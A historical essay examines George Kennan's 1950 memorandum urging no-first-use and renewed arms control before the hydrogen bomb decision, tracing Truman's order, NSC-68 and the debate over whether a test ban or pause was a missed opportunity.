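# George Kennan's 1950 memorandum on atomic weapons and the case for a missed chance at arms control

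## How the United States decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb

On 20 January 1950 the American diplomat George Kennan finished a long State Department memorandum urging the United States to stop relying on the first use of atomic weapons (using them before an enemy had) and to try again for international control before committing itself to the hydrogen bomb. Eleven days later President Harry Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue. People still cite the memorandum as evidence that Washington missed a chance to halt the arms race, and the episode is now cited in arguments about how governments should handle advanced AI.

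Kennan, then 45, was the State Department's best-known authority on the Soviet Union and had made his name by telling Washington not to trust Moscow. According to American Heritage's *The Great Foreign-Policy Fight*, he served in Portugal and London during the war before going to Moscow as minister-counselor. From there, in February 1946, he sent the "Long Telegram", a cable that laid the groundwork for containment, the policy of blocking Soviet expansion by steady pressure short of war. *Measures Short of War* collects his lectures at the National War College from the following academic year. In 1947 he became head of the Policy Planning Staff, the department's long-range planning office. According to the chapter on NSC-68 in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, Kennan's former deputy Nitze had that job by 17 January 1950. Kennan was then counselor, a senior adviser to Secretary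 of State Dean Acheson.

### Fission and fusion

The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki got their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy uranium or plutonium nuclei. A hydrogen bomb gets most of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. The fuel American scientists had in mind in 1949 was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium fuses only at enormous temperatures, so a fission bomb would have to serve as the "match", as David Lilienthal explained to Truman in *Memorandum for the President by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1949). Lilienthal chaired the commission, the civilian agency that made the country's atomic weapons.

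Fission and fusion release comparable amounts of energy per pound of fuel, but a fusion bomb can hold more fuel. Uranium or plutonium starts a chain reaction by itself once too much of it is in one place, which limits the size of a fission bomb. Deuterium must be ignited and is cheap, so a designer who had solved the problem of ignition could keep adding more. The commission expected a bomb 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. The area destroyed would grow more slowly than the energy, roughly with its two-thirds power, because the radius of a blast increases roughly with the cube root of its energy. Consistent with this, Oppenheimer (1949) gave the same range for energy in *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* but estimated that the area of damage would be 20 to 100 times that of existing bombs.

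Nobody yet knew how to build "the Super", as insiders called it, or whether a fission bomb would ignite deuterium. The design would probably need tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that has to be made in reactors, and only a full test could show whether it worked. Robert Oppenheimer and the other scientists on the commission's General Advisory Committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Privately, Oppenheimer wrote in October 1949 that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work, or that anyone could get it to a target "except by ox cart".

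### The United Nations plan

In 1949, official American policy on the international control of atomic energy rested on a plan that had been deadlocked for years. The financier Bernard Baruch had presented the first version to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international agency would own the world's uranium and thorium and would build and run every plant that could make bomb material. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was in place, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment.

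The Soviet government wanted the reverse order, in which the United States would eliminate its bombs before anyone discussed inspection. It also saw the proposed agency as dominated by the United States and its allies. Either order would have put most of the risk on one side. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its atomic industry while the United States still had weapons, whereas the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

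The plan had wide support in the United Nations, but not from the Soviet Union, whose consent mattered most. Hickerson (1950), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs*, counted 40 countries in favour at Paris in 1948 and 49 behind a resolution reaffirming the plan's principles in November 1949, and identified the Soviet Union as the only obstacle. The General Assembly had asked the six powers most concerned "to determine if there exists a basis for agreement", according to a United Nations record, and they consulted privately until January 1950, when the Soviet delegation began to boycott United Nations meetings. Kennan finished his memorandum that month.

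### From the Soviet test to the special committee

Early in September 1949, filter papers from an American aircraft over the Pacific picked up radioactive material that looked like fresh fission debris. More flights followed, and laboratories compared hundreds of samples. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, a panel of scientists found on 19 September that the evidence was consistent with the explosion of an atomic bomb on 29 August. Truman was not quite convinced and was reluctant to add to the alarm over Britain's devaluation of the pound, but on 23 September he told the country about the explosion. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb about two years earlier than American intelligence had predicted.

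Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, wanted a reply on the same scale. On 5 October he wrote to his colleagues that "the time has come for a quantum jump", by which he meant a commitment of talent and money comparable to the wartime bomb project. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, quoted Strauss's memorandum in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books and called it the first recorded recommendation of its kind. Strauss also had lunch with Admiral Sidney Souers, executive secretary of the National Security Council, who then discovered that President Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super. Truman was interested at once and wanted Strauss to force the issue up to the White House quickly. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were already lobbying for the weapon, and within days they had the support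 of Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

Lilienthal turned to the General Advisory Committee. Its special meeting opened on 28 October, and Kennan answered questions about the Soviet Union for most of an hour. A week earlier Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly to oppose exploration of this weapon". By 30 October he and the seven other members present had agreed that an all-out effort to develop the bomb would be wrong. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional promise never to build it, while Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted to make the promise conditional on a Soviet one.

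The committee's six-member majority argued that the Super was meant to devastate a vast area with one explosion, so using it meant deciding to kill civilians in enormous numbers. Because its power had no built-in limit, they warned, it "might become a weapon of genocide", and no military gain could outweigh that. They answered the objection that the Russians might build one anyway by saying that an American programme would not stop them, and that if the Russians ever used such a bomb, the large American stock of fission bombs could do comparable damage in return. Finally, they hoped to set limits on total war by example, which was their weakest argument. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and to James Conant, the president of Harvard and the committee's firmest opponent of the Super, and could not understand why American restraint should produce Soviet restraint. Bundy, who admired Oppenheimer,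 found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason why it should.

In the same report, the scientists asked for studies of how to produce more fissionable material and for a stronger effort on battlefield atomic weapons, so they were not calling for disarmament.

The commissioners split three to two, and on 9 November they sent Truman both opinions. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the bomb "at this time". Lilienthal thought it would add little to the damage the United States could already inflict and would deepen an American habit of treating atomic weapons as cheap security. Smyth pointed out that a decision to hold off was easier to reverse than a decision to go full speed ahead. The dissenters, Strauss and Gordon Dean, proposed approaching Moscow secretly about controls and, if that failed and the military agreed, building the bomb. But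 Strauss (1949) left out the approach to Moscow when he set out his own case on 25 November in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He recommended development at the highest priority, subject to the advice of the Defense and State Departments, and doubted that "a government of atheists" would hold back on moral grounds.

Truman gave the question to a special committee of Acheson, Lilienthal and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Its first meeting went so badly that Acheson carried drafts between Johnson and Lilienthal for weeks rather than put them in a room together again, and the committee met only once more.

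The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) meanwhile set out the military's view in a memorandum to Johnson on 23 November. Their two most important arguments were that a Soviet hydrogen bomb "without such possession by the United States would be intolerable" and that an American decision to abstain "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". They added that the bomb might deter war, would give planners more flexibility and could replace a larger number of fission bombs, and they held that all this "decisively" outweighed any moral objection. The two main arguments are hard to answer as a case against the United States giving up the weapon alone, which is what the General Advisory Committee's majority had proposed by asking for an unconditional promise not to develop it.

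### A debate among a few people

Everyone involved accepted Truman's rule that the existence of the issue was secret. A senator let it slip on television on 1 November, but nearly three weeks passed before a newspaper reported it. Staff at the commission's headquarters treated the scientists' report as too sensitive to discuss. Yet the commissioners had told Truman that public discussion was "necessary" and "desirable", and that the principles of the bomb were so well known that a general discussion would reveal no secrets. The General Advisory Committee had asked for enough declassification to allow a public statement. The chiefs disagreed and wanted even the finding on whether the bomb was feasible kept at the highest classification.

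Secrecy also divided insiders from one another. Kennan, the State Department's senior adviser on the subject, by Bundy's account "never knew, and never asked to know" how many fission bombs the United States had, how many it could make before anyone had a hydrogen bomb, or how powerful they were. This was a serious handicap, because whether the country could do without the Super depended largely on whether its existing stockpile was enough to deter or answer a Soviet Super.

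In the middle of January the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, and then James Reston of *The New York Times*, wrote about the issue at length. Truman was furious and responded by speeding up his decision. By 19 January he thought the chiefs' position "made good sense", and he let Acheson know he wanted the special committee's report soon. The final version of Kennan's memorandum is dated the next day.

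### The orders of January and March

Acheson had been uneasy about the Super and in November had raised the idea of a moratorium on it, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949). By late January he saw no way to avoid finding out whether it would work. To win his colleagues' agreement, he struck out a paragraph for Johnson that would have explicitly deferred the decision on development, and added a general review of military and foreign policy for Lilienthal. That review became NSC-68, the strategy paper of April 1950.

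On 31 January the three men met, approved two pages of recommendations and took them straight to the president. The meeting with him lasted seven minutes. Truman did not read the supporting analysis, and he cut Lilienthal short when he began to explain his misgivings. "Can the Russians do it?" Truman asked. All three nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice. The account of this exchange comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who was not in the room and probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards, so retelling may have sharpened the wording. It is consistent with what Truman had already told Acheson about the chiefs' paper.

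Truman ordered less than a crash programme that day. In his letter to Lilienthal (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950), he directed the commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and left the commission and the Defense Department to set the scale and pace of the work together. The public announcement, the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), was even milder, saying that the commission was to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. *The New York Times* nevertheless reported that Truman had ordered the bomb built.

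The newspaper had a point. As Foster later reminded Acheson in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the order also covered the bomb's casing and fittings and the means of carrying it to a target, which a physics experiment would not need. The special committee had asked whether a programme to establish feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" that would follow, a passage the National Security Council's *NSC 68* later quoted. Acheson expected that it would, and thought the country would promptly start making the bomb if it worked.

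Early in March, before anyone knew whether a hydrogen bomb would work, Truman issued a second, secret order calling for an all-out effort and approved preparations to produce thermonuclear materials in quantity. This crash programme immediately affected the commission's other work. As Hewlett and Duncan describe, the commission indefinitely postponed a reactor that General Electric hoped would generate electricity while making its own fuel, and the company moved about half the laboratory's staff to work for the plutonium plant at Hanford. In May the commission's general manager went to Delaware to ask the chemical company du Pont to design, build and run a new set of reactors. The commission's planners wanted these reactors to be good at making plutonium as well as tritium, in case the hydrogen bomb proved impossible.

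## What the memorandum argued and how the government answered it

Kennan's paper of 20 January takes up 23 pages of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published record of its own documents. Its subject is the international control of atomic energy, but in the extracts reprinted on *George F. Kennan on the Web*, he first asks what the United States wanted its weapons of mass destruction for. One possibility was to use them "deliberately, immediately, and unhesitatingly" in any war with the Soviet Union. The other was to keep them only to deter others from using such weapons, and perhaps to retaliate if they did. He wrote that a whole series of decisions depended on the answer, including what to do about international control.

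The government had left this question open on purpose. In September 1948 the executive secretary of the National Security Council submitted a draft report on atomic warfare. It concluded that the United States had nothing to gain from formally deciding to use atomic weapons in a war, or at least nothing worth the risk of raising the subject. It also concluded that the country should not promise to give up its right to use them while there was no accepted system of international control.

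Kennan thought military planners were deciding the matter by default. According to the State Department's minutes, he said at a meeting with Acheson on 3 November 1949 that the United States was so far behind in conventional arms, and the bomb so attractive to strategic planners, that the country might find "our whole policy tied to the atom bomb". *Containing the Atom* (Pauly 2010) quotes his related worry that a country relying on these weapons would have almost no choice but to use them once a war began.

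### What followed from each answer

If the United States planned to use atomic weapons from the first days of a war, it would want as many as its target lists called for, and a bomb hundreds of times as powerful would be worth having if it worked. Abolition would be a serious loss, because it would remove the weapon its war plans depended on and leave the Soviet army where it was. Such a government could keep proposing abolition, but it would have good reason to hope the other side refused.

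A draft of Kennan's paper described the United Nations plan as "a good position to rest on if, and as long as" Washington did not want control or prohibition but felt obliged to hold out for some plan. The sentence is missing from the final version. Hickerson, who ran United Nations affairs at the State Department, protested that the draft's wording came close to accepting the Soviet charge of bad faith. He pointed out that the plan did provide for abolishing the bomb. He also noted that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, had claimed in one speech both that the Americans offered the plan knowing Moscow would refuse it and that it was a Wall Street plot to get control of the world's atomic resources, two charges that seemed to contradict each other.

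Hickerson was right about the text of the plan. But later in the same memorandum he wrote that he had "assumed all along" that if Moscow accepted, the Western powers would insist on substantial cuts in the Soviet army before carrying the plan out. This is very nearly Kennan's point. Hickerson, a senior official who defended the plan, did not expect the United States to give up its bombs on the terms it had offered, because the bomb was, in the words of General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, "our chief offensive weapon".

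Kennan wrote that if the United States chose a retaliation-only policy instead, and its Atlantic allies came to agree, it could take a public position much like the Soviet government's. It would say that it deplored these weapons and did not intend to use them first against anyone. It would use them only with the greatest reluctance, if an enemy's methods of warfare forced it to. Until there was an agreement to abolish them under suitable safeguards, it would hold only enough to make it "suicidal folly" for anyone else to use them against the United States or its allies.

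That last rule matters most for the hydrogen bomb. Kennan was an energetic opponent of the weapon, as Pauly says, but the memorandum's reasoning supports delay, not permanent refusal. The government was to decide what its atomic weapons were for, and try again for control on that basis, before committing itself to the hydrogen bomb. The majority of the General Advisory Committee had wanted an unconditional promise never to build it. Under Kennan's rule, the United States might have needed one if its fission bombs were too few or too weak to make a Soviet attack suicidal. He could not say whether the existing bombs were enough, because he had never asked how many there were.

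If the Soviet army invaded Western Europe without using atomic weapons, the retaliation-only rule would also leave the United States and its allies to stop it with conventional forces that Kennan himself had called inadequate. Hickerson thought it made "absolutely no sense" to give up the bomb without matching cuts in Soviet striking power, and he applied this objection to both Kennan's proposals and the United Nations plan.

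Kennan's answer, at least in November, was political. He told Acheson that the key was Germany. The Russians would not withdraw from eastern Europe until its countries had an alternative to joining the American camp and there was a German settlement that both sides could accept. He asked what the United States would accomplish by developing the Super without showing Moscow "any ray of light". Such a settlement would have reduced the need for the bomb, but it was a far bigger undertaking than changing atomic policy, and nobody at the meeting had a way to get it quickly.

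### Weapons that leave no room for surrender

The moral part of the memorandum rests on a claim about the purpose of war. Kennan wrote that conventional weapons had by and large allowed for surrender. They were designed to spare the unarmed, who counted as having already submitted, and soldiers ready to lay down their arms. This reflected the idea that war is a means to an end that involves people's beliefs and attitudes and is achieved when they submit to a new political will. Such an end may be harsh, but it leaves people alive to submit. Weapons of mass destruction, he wrote, "do not have this quality".

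The moral and political arguments are nearly the same. If a war is meant to change how Russia is governed or how its government behaves abroad, a weapon that kills whole cities of Russians is badly suited to that purpose.

Hickerson thought the paper was "permeated" with the assumption that using the atomic bomb was wrong in a way that using other weapons was not. He rejected this assumption because other weapons also killed and maimed, only on a smaller scale. He thought the only way to prevent atomic war was to prevent war between countries that had atomic weapons. The November meeting had reached a similar conclusion. Acheson summed up its unanimous view that, under any system of control or prohibition, a war would become an atomic war between one and a half and two and a half years after it began.

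Hickerson's objection does not answer Kennan's moral argument. Kennan's concern was whether a weapon leaves people the chance to surrender, and scale matters only because a very large explosion leaves them none. A better objection is that British and American bombers had burned Hamburg and Tokyo with ordinary incendiaries. Kennan's distinction between kinds of weapon was really a distinction between ways of fighting, and his own side had already fought in the way he condemned before Hiroshima. This weakens his case against the fission bomb, which an army could at least aim at troops or an airfield, much more than his case against the hydrogen bomb, which was expected to devastate a far larger area.

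Acheson's estimate is harder to rebut. If any long war between the two powers would become atomic, abolition would only delay the use of atomic weapons by a year or two. It would still rule out a surprise atomic attack and give governments time to stop the war, but that is well short of getting rid of the weapon.

### Control without large reactors

In 1947 Arthur Squires and Cuthbert Daniel published a different approach to control in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which became known in the State Department as the suppression formula. The United Nations plan was intrusive because it allowed large atomic plants to exist. A reactor that makes electricity from uranium also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. The plan therefore needed an international agency to make sure that none of the material was diverted.

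Squires and Daniel proposed to do without the plants, an idea they called an "international moratorium on atomic energy for power uses" in the title of a 1948 article. Countries would forgo large-scale atomic activity, so there would be no dangerous plants for an agency to run. Inspectors would no longer have to work out whether the staff of a lawful reactor were diverting a few kilograms of plutonium a year, because any large reactor would itself be a violation. A government that decided to cheat would have to build its plants first, which takes time and is hard to hide, so the other parties would have some warning. Countries would have to give up the prospect of atomic electricity, which none yet had but many hoped for.

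Hickerson read a draft that offered the formula as a temporary plan, and he called it the "backbone" of the draft's main proposal. The State Department's editors could not identify that draft, and at least one of its sentences is missing from the finished paper. His remark is therefore good evidence of what the draft proposed but weaker evidence of what the finished paper did.

He had several objections. The Soviet government had known about the formula since 1947 and had made no new proposals since June of that year, so he saw no reason for Washington to make the next move. Soviet speakers already accused America's "ruling circles" of wanting to keep atomic energy from workers in countries short of coal and oil, and an American proposal to give up atomic power would give them excellent propaganda. He also found the inspection provisions inadequate in some respects and doubted that Moscow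 would accept them any more readily than those of the United Nations plan.

The first of these is weak, because Moscow had only been silent about a magazine article, and the United States had made no offer for it to refuse. Inspection is the serious difficulty. The formula makes inspectors' work easier at any site they can visit, but they would still have to search the whole Soviet Union for hidden plants, which Stalin's government would not allow. The formula also doesn't help them find bomb material that a country has already made, and the Soviet Union had made some by 1950.

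A new proposal also faced obstacles at home. At the November meeting Adrian Fisher, the department's legal adviser, said the "ghost" of the 1946 plans would haunt any proposal that differed from them, and that only a group of elder statesmen could lay it to rest. Bundy reports in The New York Review of Books that Oppenheimer also warned Kennan that autumn. Oppenheimer said any plan less binding than the existing one would cause so much argument inside the government that it could not be approved in time to affect the decision on the hydrogen bomb.

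### Acheson and Nitze

Acheson took Kennan's early version seriously enough to improvise a plan of his own. He suggested taking the disputes with Moscow one at a time: the Super, the fission bomb, conventional arms, Germany, Japan, subversion. Negotiators would work out a tentative treaty on each, and at the end both governments would consider the treaties together. To create some confidence, they would begin with a "two-year vacation" from work on the Super, with four observers from each side living in the other's country. If the Russians would not accept observers, Acheson was willing to go without inspection, on the theory that nobody could finish the Super in two years anyway. At the least, he said, the two sides would be talking instead of "exchanging glassy stares".

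By the end of the meeting Acheson was thinking of a moratorium of 18 to 24 months, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary". If it produced no agreement, the United States would go ahead with both kinds of bomb. This was bolder than anything he later put to Truman, and in one respect bolder than the formula in Kennan's draft, since it didn't require inspectors. But Kennan was asking whether the country should rely on the weapons at all, while Acheson meant the pause partly as preparation for an arms build-up. He saw it as time for the public to get used to the idea and for the economy to be put in order.

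Nitze was more sceptical of restraint. He told the same meeting that the burden of proof should fall on those who said the Super would bring its owner no advantage in power. Yet on 17 January, three days before Kennan finished, he sent Acheson a long memorandum that came close to Kennan's position on first use. The chapter on NSC-68 in *America's Cold Warrior* quotes the memorandum's main recommendation, that a study of the hydrogen bomb's consequences should start from a "preliminary presumption" in favour of revising strategic plans so that they "would permit of a use policy restricted to retaliation".

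The word "permit" is important because existing plans did not permit a policy of using atomic weapons only in retaliation. They relied on these weapons to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Kennan thought the government should first decide on retaliation only, then fit its forces and diplomacy to that decision. Nitze put the forces first. Two days after receiving Nitze's memorandum, Acheson told Admiral Souers that a paper reexamining the country's basic assumptions was in preparation. That paper became NSC-68.

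### Who read the paper, and when

According to Bundy, nobody sent Kennan's paper to Acheson until Truman had made up his mind. The dates support this, since Truman had accepted the Joint Chiefs' position by the day before Kennan finished. But Truman did not formally decide until 31 January, so Acheson could have read the paper before he signed the recommendation to go ahead. On 24 January Hickerson sent the department's secretariat a copy of his criticisms for Acheson, in case Acheson had not seen them.

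Bundy also found that no one ever proposed a retaliation-only policy to Truman, although the idea had support. Conant opposed using the bomb now that the Russians had one. Nitze thought early in 1950 that the State Department should probably press the case for the policy, and after the president's announcement Hans Bethe led a group of twelve physicists in a public appeal for it.

It is more accurate to say that Acheson overrode Kennan than that Truman did. Acheson had heard the core of the case from Kennan in person and then recommended the opposite course, in large part because the Russians were probably already at work on the bomb. Truman did not hear Kennan's argument and reject it. But the government did override Kennan on the order of its decisions. On 31 January Truman directed Acheson and Johnson to re-examine the country's objectives and strategic plans in the light of Soviet atomic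 capabilities. Kennan had wanted roughly this inquiry to come first, but Truman ordered it on the same day as the work on the bomb.

### NSC-68's answer

Nitze's team wrote the review between February and April, and it became the National Security Council paper NSC-68. The paper started from an intelligence estimate of the Soviet stockpile: 10 to 20 fission bombs in mid-1950, 25 to 45 in mid-1951, 45 to 90 in mid-1952, 70 to 135 in mid-1953 and 200 in mid-1954. It judged that by mid-1954 a surprise attack could seriously damage vital centres of the United States unless American defences improved. Hickerson had assumed in January that the United States could stay well ahead in atomic weapons, probably indefinitely. NSC-68 argued that staying ahead would not be enough once the Soviet Union had enough bombs to do great harm.

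NSC 68 advised against a no-first-use declaration. It argued that, with the West so weak in conventional arms, Moscow would read the promise as an admission of weakness, and the allies would read it as a sign that the United States meant to abandon them. It also argued that the promise would probably do little good, because Soviet leaders would pay more attention to what American forces could do than to what Washington said it would do with them. Finally, it argued that the United States could not make the promise in good faith until it was confident of reaching its objectives without atomic weapons.

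The argument about the allies is the strongest of these, and Kennan had half conceded it by making his public declaration wait for their agreement. The argument about good faith draws a different conclusion from his own premise. He had reasoned that a country dependent on first use could not honestly seek abolition, so it should end that dependence. The drafters agreed that the country was dependent on first use, but concluded that a promise not to use atomic weapons first would have to wait until the army was bigger. Meanwhile, they argued, the country should add to its atomic stockpile and make hydrogen bombs if these proved feasible and added significantly to its strength.

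Readers still disagree about how far this was a commitment to first use. Pauly counts Nitze among the hawks who helped build the tradition of not using nuclear weapons, and reads NSC-68 as inclined against their use. The chapter in *America's Cold Warrior* finds NSC-68's attitude no different from that of the existing war plans. Both readings have some support. The drafters wrote that effectively eliminating atomic weapons from peacetime armaments would benefit the United States in the long term, and they wanted conventional forces large enough to make the country less dependent on atomic weapons. But they did not change the plans for a war in 1950 or 1951.

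They wanted stricter international control than the United Nations plan required. An international body would have to own the raw materials and run the dangerous plants, and inspectors would need continuous, unlimited access to all of the Soviet Union. Every plant that could make fissionable material in quantity would also have to be destroyed, to ensure a useful interval between a violation and a new stock of bombs. This last requirement was the central idea of the suppression formula, here added to international ownership instead of replacing it. They did not expect any of these terms to be negotiable until Soviet policy had changed drastically, so they could hope for control only after the Cold War had gone America's way.

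One passage in the same discussion supports Kennan's argument. The drafters noted that the more fissionable material the Soviet Union made, the more it could hide from inspectors, so an early agreement would be safer than a late one. A hydrogen bomb would multiply the damage that a given amount of hidden material could do. If that is right, waiting for the Soviet government to change its attitude while both countries worked on the hydrogen bomb made control harder to achieve. The drafters accepted this drawback because they did not believe an early agreement was possible.

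Acheson did not ask for another look at the United Nations plan until 20 April, eleven weeks after Truman's order. In *The Acting Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Pike told him that the commission and its General Advisory Committee had re-examined the plan, including the scientific findings behind it.

### From paper to policy

Truman received NSC-68 on 7 April but did not yet approve it. Secretary Johnson had promised him to hold down military spending, and at a meeting on the draft on 22 March Johnson had refused to hear its conclusions and stormed out. Nitze's group thought the whole security effort would cost about $50 billion a year. They left the figure out because, as Nitze admitted in 1953, the other departments would never have agreed to the paper with it included. He expected to need a public campaign to win the money.

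The North Korean invasion of South Korea in June made the campaign unnecessary. In February Nitze had warned that Moscow was becoming more willing to take risks, and listed the Korean peninsula among the places where it might test American resolve. The attack looked like proof to people in Washington who remembered Hitler's invasion of Poland. The United States also needed more soldiers immediately, whatever one thought of Nitze's wider argument. Johnson himself approved raising the army from 630,000 men to 834,000. Truman finally approved NSC-68, and the defence budget for the next fiscal year tripled.

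Nitze had wanted the larger army in place before the United States could promise to use atomic weapons only in retaliation. By the time the army grew, the promise had dropped out of the discussion. Bundy traces this to the winter before the Korean War, when the military insisted that the country needed and could achieve a usable nuclear superiority.

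## Whether an opportunity was missed

A government can make a bad decision without missing an opportunity. The United States missed one in 1950 only if it had an alternative it could have adopted and the Soviet government might have been willing to go along. The United States also had to be able to detect cheating and withstand the consequences if the attempt failed, and the result had to last long enough to matter.

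The best-known claims that Washington missed a chance are more cautious than the phrase "missed chance" suggests. In *The Illusion of Nuclear Security*, Kennan (1981) traced the arms race to the American refusal to rule out first use, and wrote that this refusal had made his country its "leading and driving force". He dated this view to 1949–50, when he had to take a position on the hydrogen bomb, but he did not say that Stalin would have made a deal. His hopes were for the 1980s, when he thought the prospects for control would be "not at all unfavorable" if the United States gave up first use, sought deep cuts in both arsenals and agreed to remove nuclear weapons from Western Europe. In spring 1982 he joined Bundy, the former defence secretary Robert McNamara and the former arms negotiator Gerard Smith in a *Foreign Affairs* article that also addressed current policy, proposing no first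 use. American Heritage called Kennan's alternative "the road not taken", and Kennan himself claimed little more than that.

Bundy went further in his May 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, writing that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed". He meant a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which Kennan had not proposed. Bundy thought the idea of a retaliation-only policy came too early and drew attention away from the test ban. He did not claim that Stalin would have promptly accepted a ban, or that a ban would have permanently prevented hydrogen bombs. In his later book on nuclear decisions, he still called the Fermi–Rabi proposal the "neglected alternative", according to a review in the same publication.

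### Four proposals

It is easy to run together four ideas that asked for different things.

| Proposal | What it asked for | Soviet consent | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi and Rabi, October 1949 | A mutual pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb | Needed | Detect tests from a distance |
| Acheson, November 1949 | A pause of 18 to 24 months in work on the bomb | Wanted, but not essential | A few observers, or nothing |
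| Kennan, January 1950 | A retaliation-only policy and new talks on control | Needed only for control | Inspectors, for any control agreement |
| Bush, 1952 | A delay of the first American test and a mutual promise not to test | Needed only for the promise | Detect tests from a distance |

Fermi and Rabi worded their proposal loosely. They wanted the president to announce that it was wrong to start developing the weapon and "at the same time" to invite other countries to join a pledge. Read literally, this means the United States would renounce the bomb first and hope others followed. According to the main report of the General Advisory Committee, some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. Bundy used this version, and he also changed what the parties would promise. The Fermi–Rabi pledge covered development and construction, which outsiders could not see.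 Bundy's treaty would ban only test explosions with thermonuclear reactions large enough to reach the international atmosphere, so both sides could continue their calculations and each would promise only what the other could check.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, came to much the same idea in 1952 while serving with Oppenheimer on a State Department panel on disarmament. Bundy became the panel's executive secretary. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. The United States would be able to tell whether the Soviets kept their promise without sending inspectors. Bush offered this only as an illustration, but he later privately argued to Acheson that the first true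 test would end the last chance of blocking the weapon.

### What Stalin might have accepted

The best reason to think Stalin might have agreed to a test ban is that it would not have required foreign inspectors or an international agency running Soviet plants, which were what he disliked most about the United Nations plan. He also had few resources to spare for another arms race. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, reports that the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for its third bomb until 28 December 1949, and by then it had already exploded the first.

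But the Soviet Union's shortage of fissionable material also gave it a reason to refuse a ban on the hydrogen bomb. A ban would have left the United States far ahead in fission bombs and denied the Soviets a weapon that gets more destruction out of scarce material.

The historical evidence about Stalin's attitude casts doubt on the idea that an opportunity was missed. Holloway describes a policy that Stalin called "tenacity and steadfastness". Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb to extract concessions, so he became more stubborn in negotiations for fear of looking weak. American officials had hoped the bomb would make him more pliable at the foreign ministers' meeting in London in September 1945, but it had the opposite effect. His other plans in early 1950 also suggest that he was not seeking a general settlement. On 30 January, the day before Truman's decision, he let the North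 Korean leader Kim Il Sung know that he was now willing to help him attack the South.

Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb had also begun well before Truman's order. According to the American Institute of Physics history *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the physicist Igor Tamm was ordered in June 1948 to help study whether such a bomb was feasible, and he brought in several students, including Andrei Sakharov. In February 1950, within a month of Truman's announcement, the Soviet Council of Ministers ordered a full development programme. The announcement may have hastened that order, but the Soviet government was already spending heavily on nuclear weapons. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that the whole atomic project involved more than 600,000 people by 1951, including about 200,000 in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium.

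Sakharov gave the bluntest testimony. In his memoirs, published in 1990, he wrote that Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing would have dissuaded them from pursuing it. He believed they would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and exploited it. Sakharov worked inside the programme, which makes his account hard to dismiss. But in early 1950 he was a 28-year-old physicist with no part in high policy, and he was writing about the United States stopping or suspending its own work, not about a treaty whose violations either side could detect. Holloway, who met Sakharov and other leading Soviet weapon scientists, also concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Moscow was unlikely to have welcomed a test ban.

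American experts were sceptical at the time. *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (Bundy, 1952) enclosed minutes of the disarmament panel's June meetings, at which an unnamed specialist on the Soviet Union said he saw no reason to delay larger American weapons. He thought the Soviet Union would build them anyway, and that its leaders would bargain seriously only once Western strength and "the facts of modern physics" had persuaded them that control was in their own interest. He did think talks between Stalin and Kennan, the new ambassador in Moscow, might produce something. The Soviet government expelled Kennan a few months later.

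Almost all the evidence suggests that Stalin would have refused an offer, though nobody can prove it because he never received one. That evidence weakens the case that the test ban or any joint pause was a missed opportunity. It does not weaken the case for a retaliation-only policy, which Truman could have adopted alone, but that policy by itself would not have limited either side's weapons.

### Detecting a violation

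Of the possible agreements, a test ban would have been the one whose violations were easiest to detect. A hydrogen bomb needed a full test before a government could rely on it in a war, and the General Advisory Committee thought a workable design might take many tests. American aircraft had already detected one Soviet atomic explosion from far away.

The trouble would have been defining a hydrogen bomb. The committee strongly favoured work on "boosted" fission bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes the fission explosion more efficient, and the United States tested one in 1951. In the same series it exploded a device called George to study a thermonuclear reaction. While working out how George would perform, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the arrangement that made the hydrogen bomb possible. A treaty against all fusion would have forbidden work that even the bomb's opponents wanted,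 while one that allowed a little fusion would have let both countries' designers get very close to the hydrogen bomb without breaking it.

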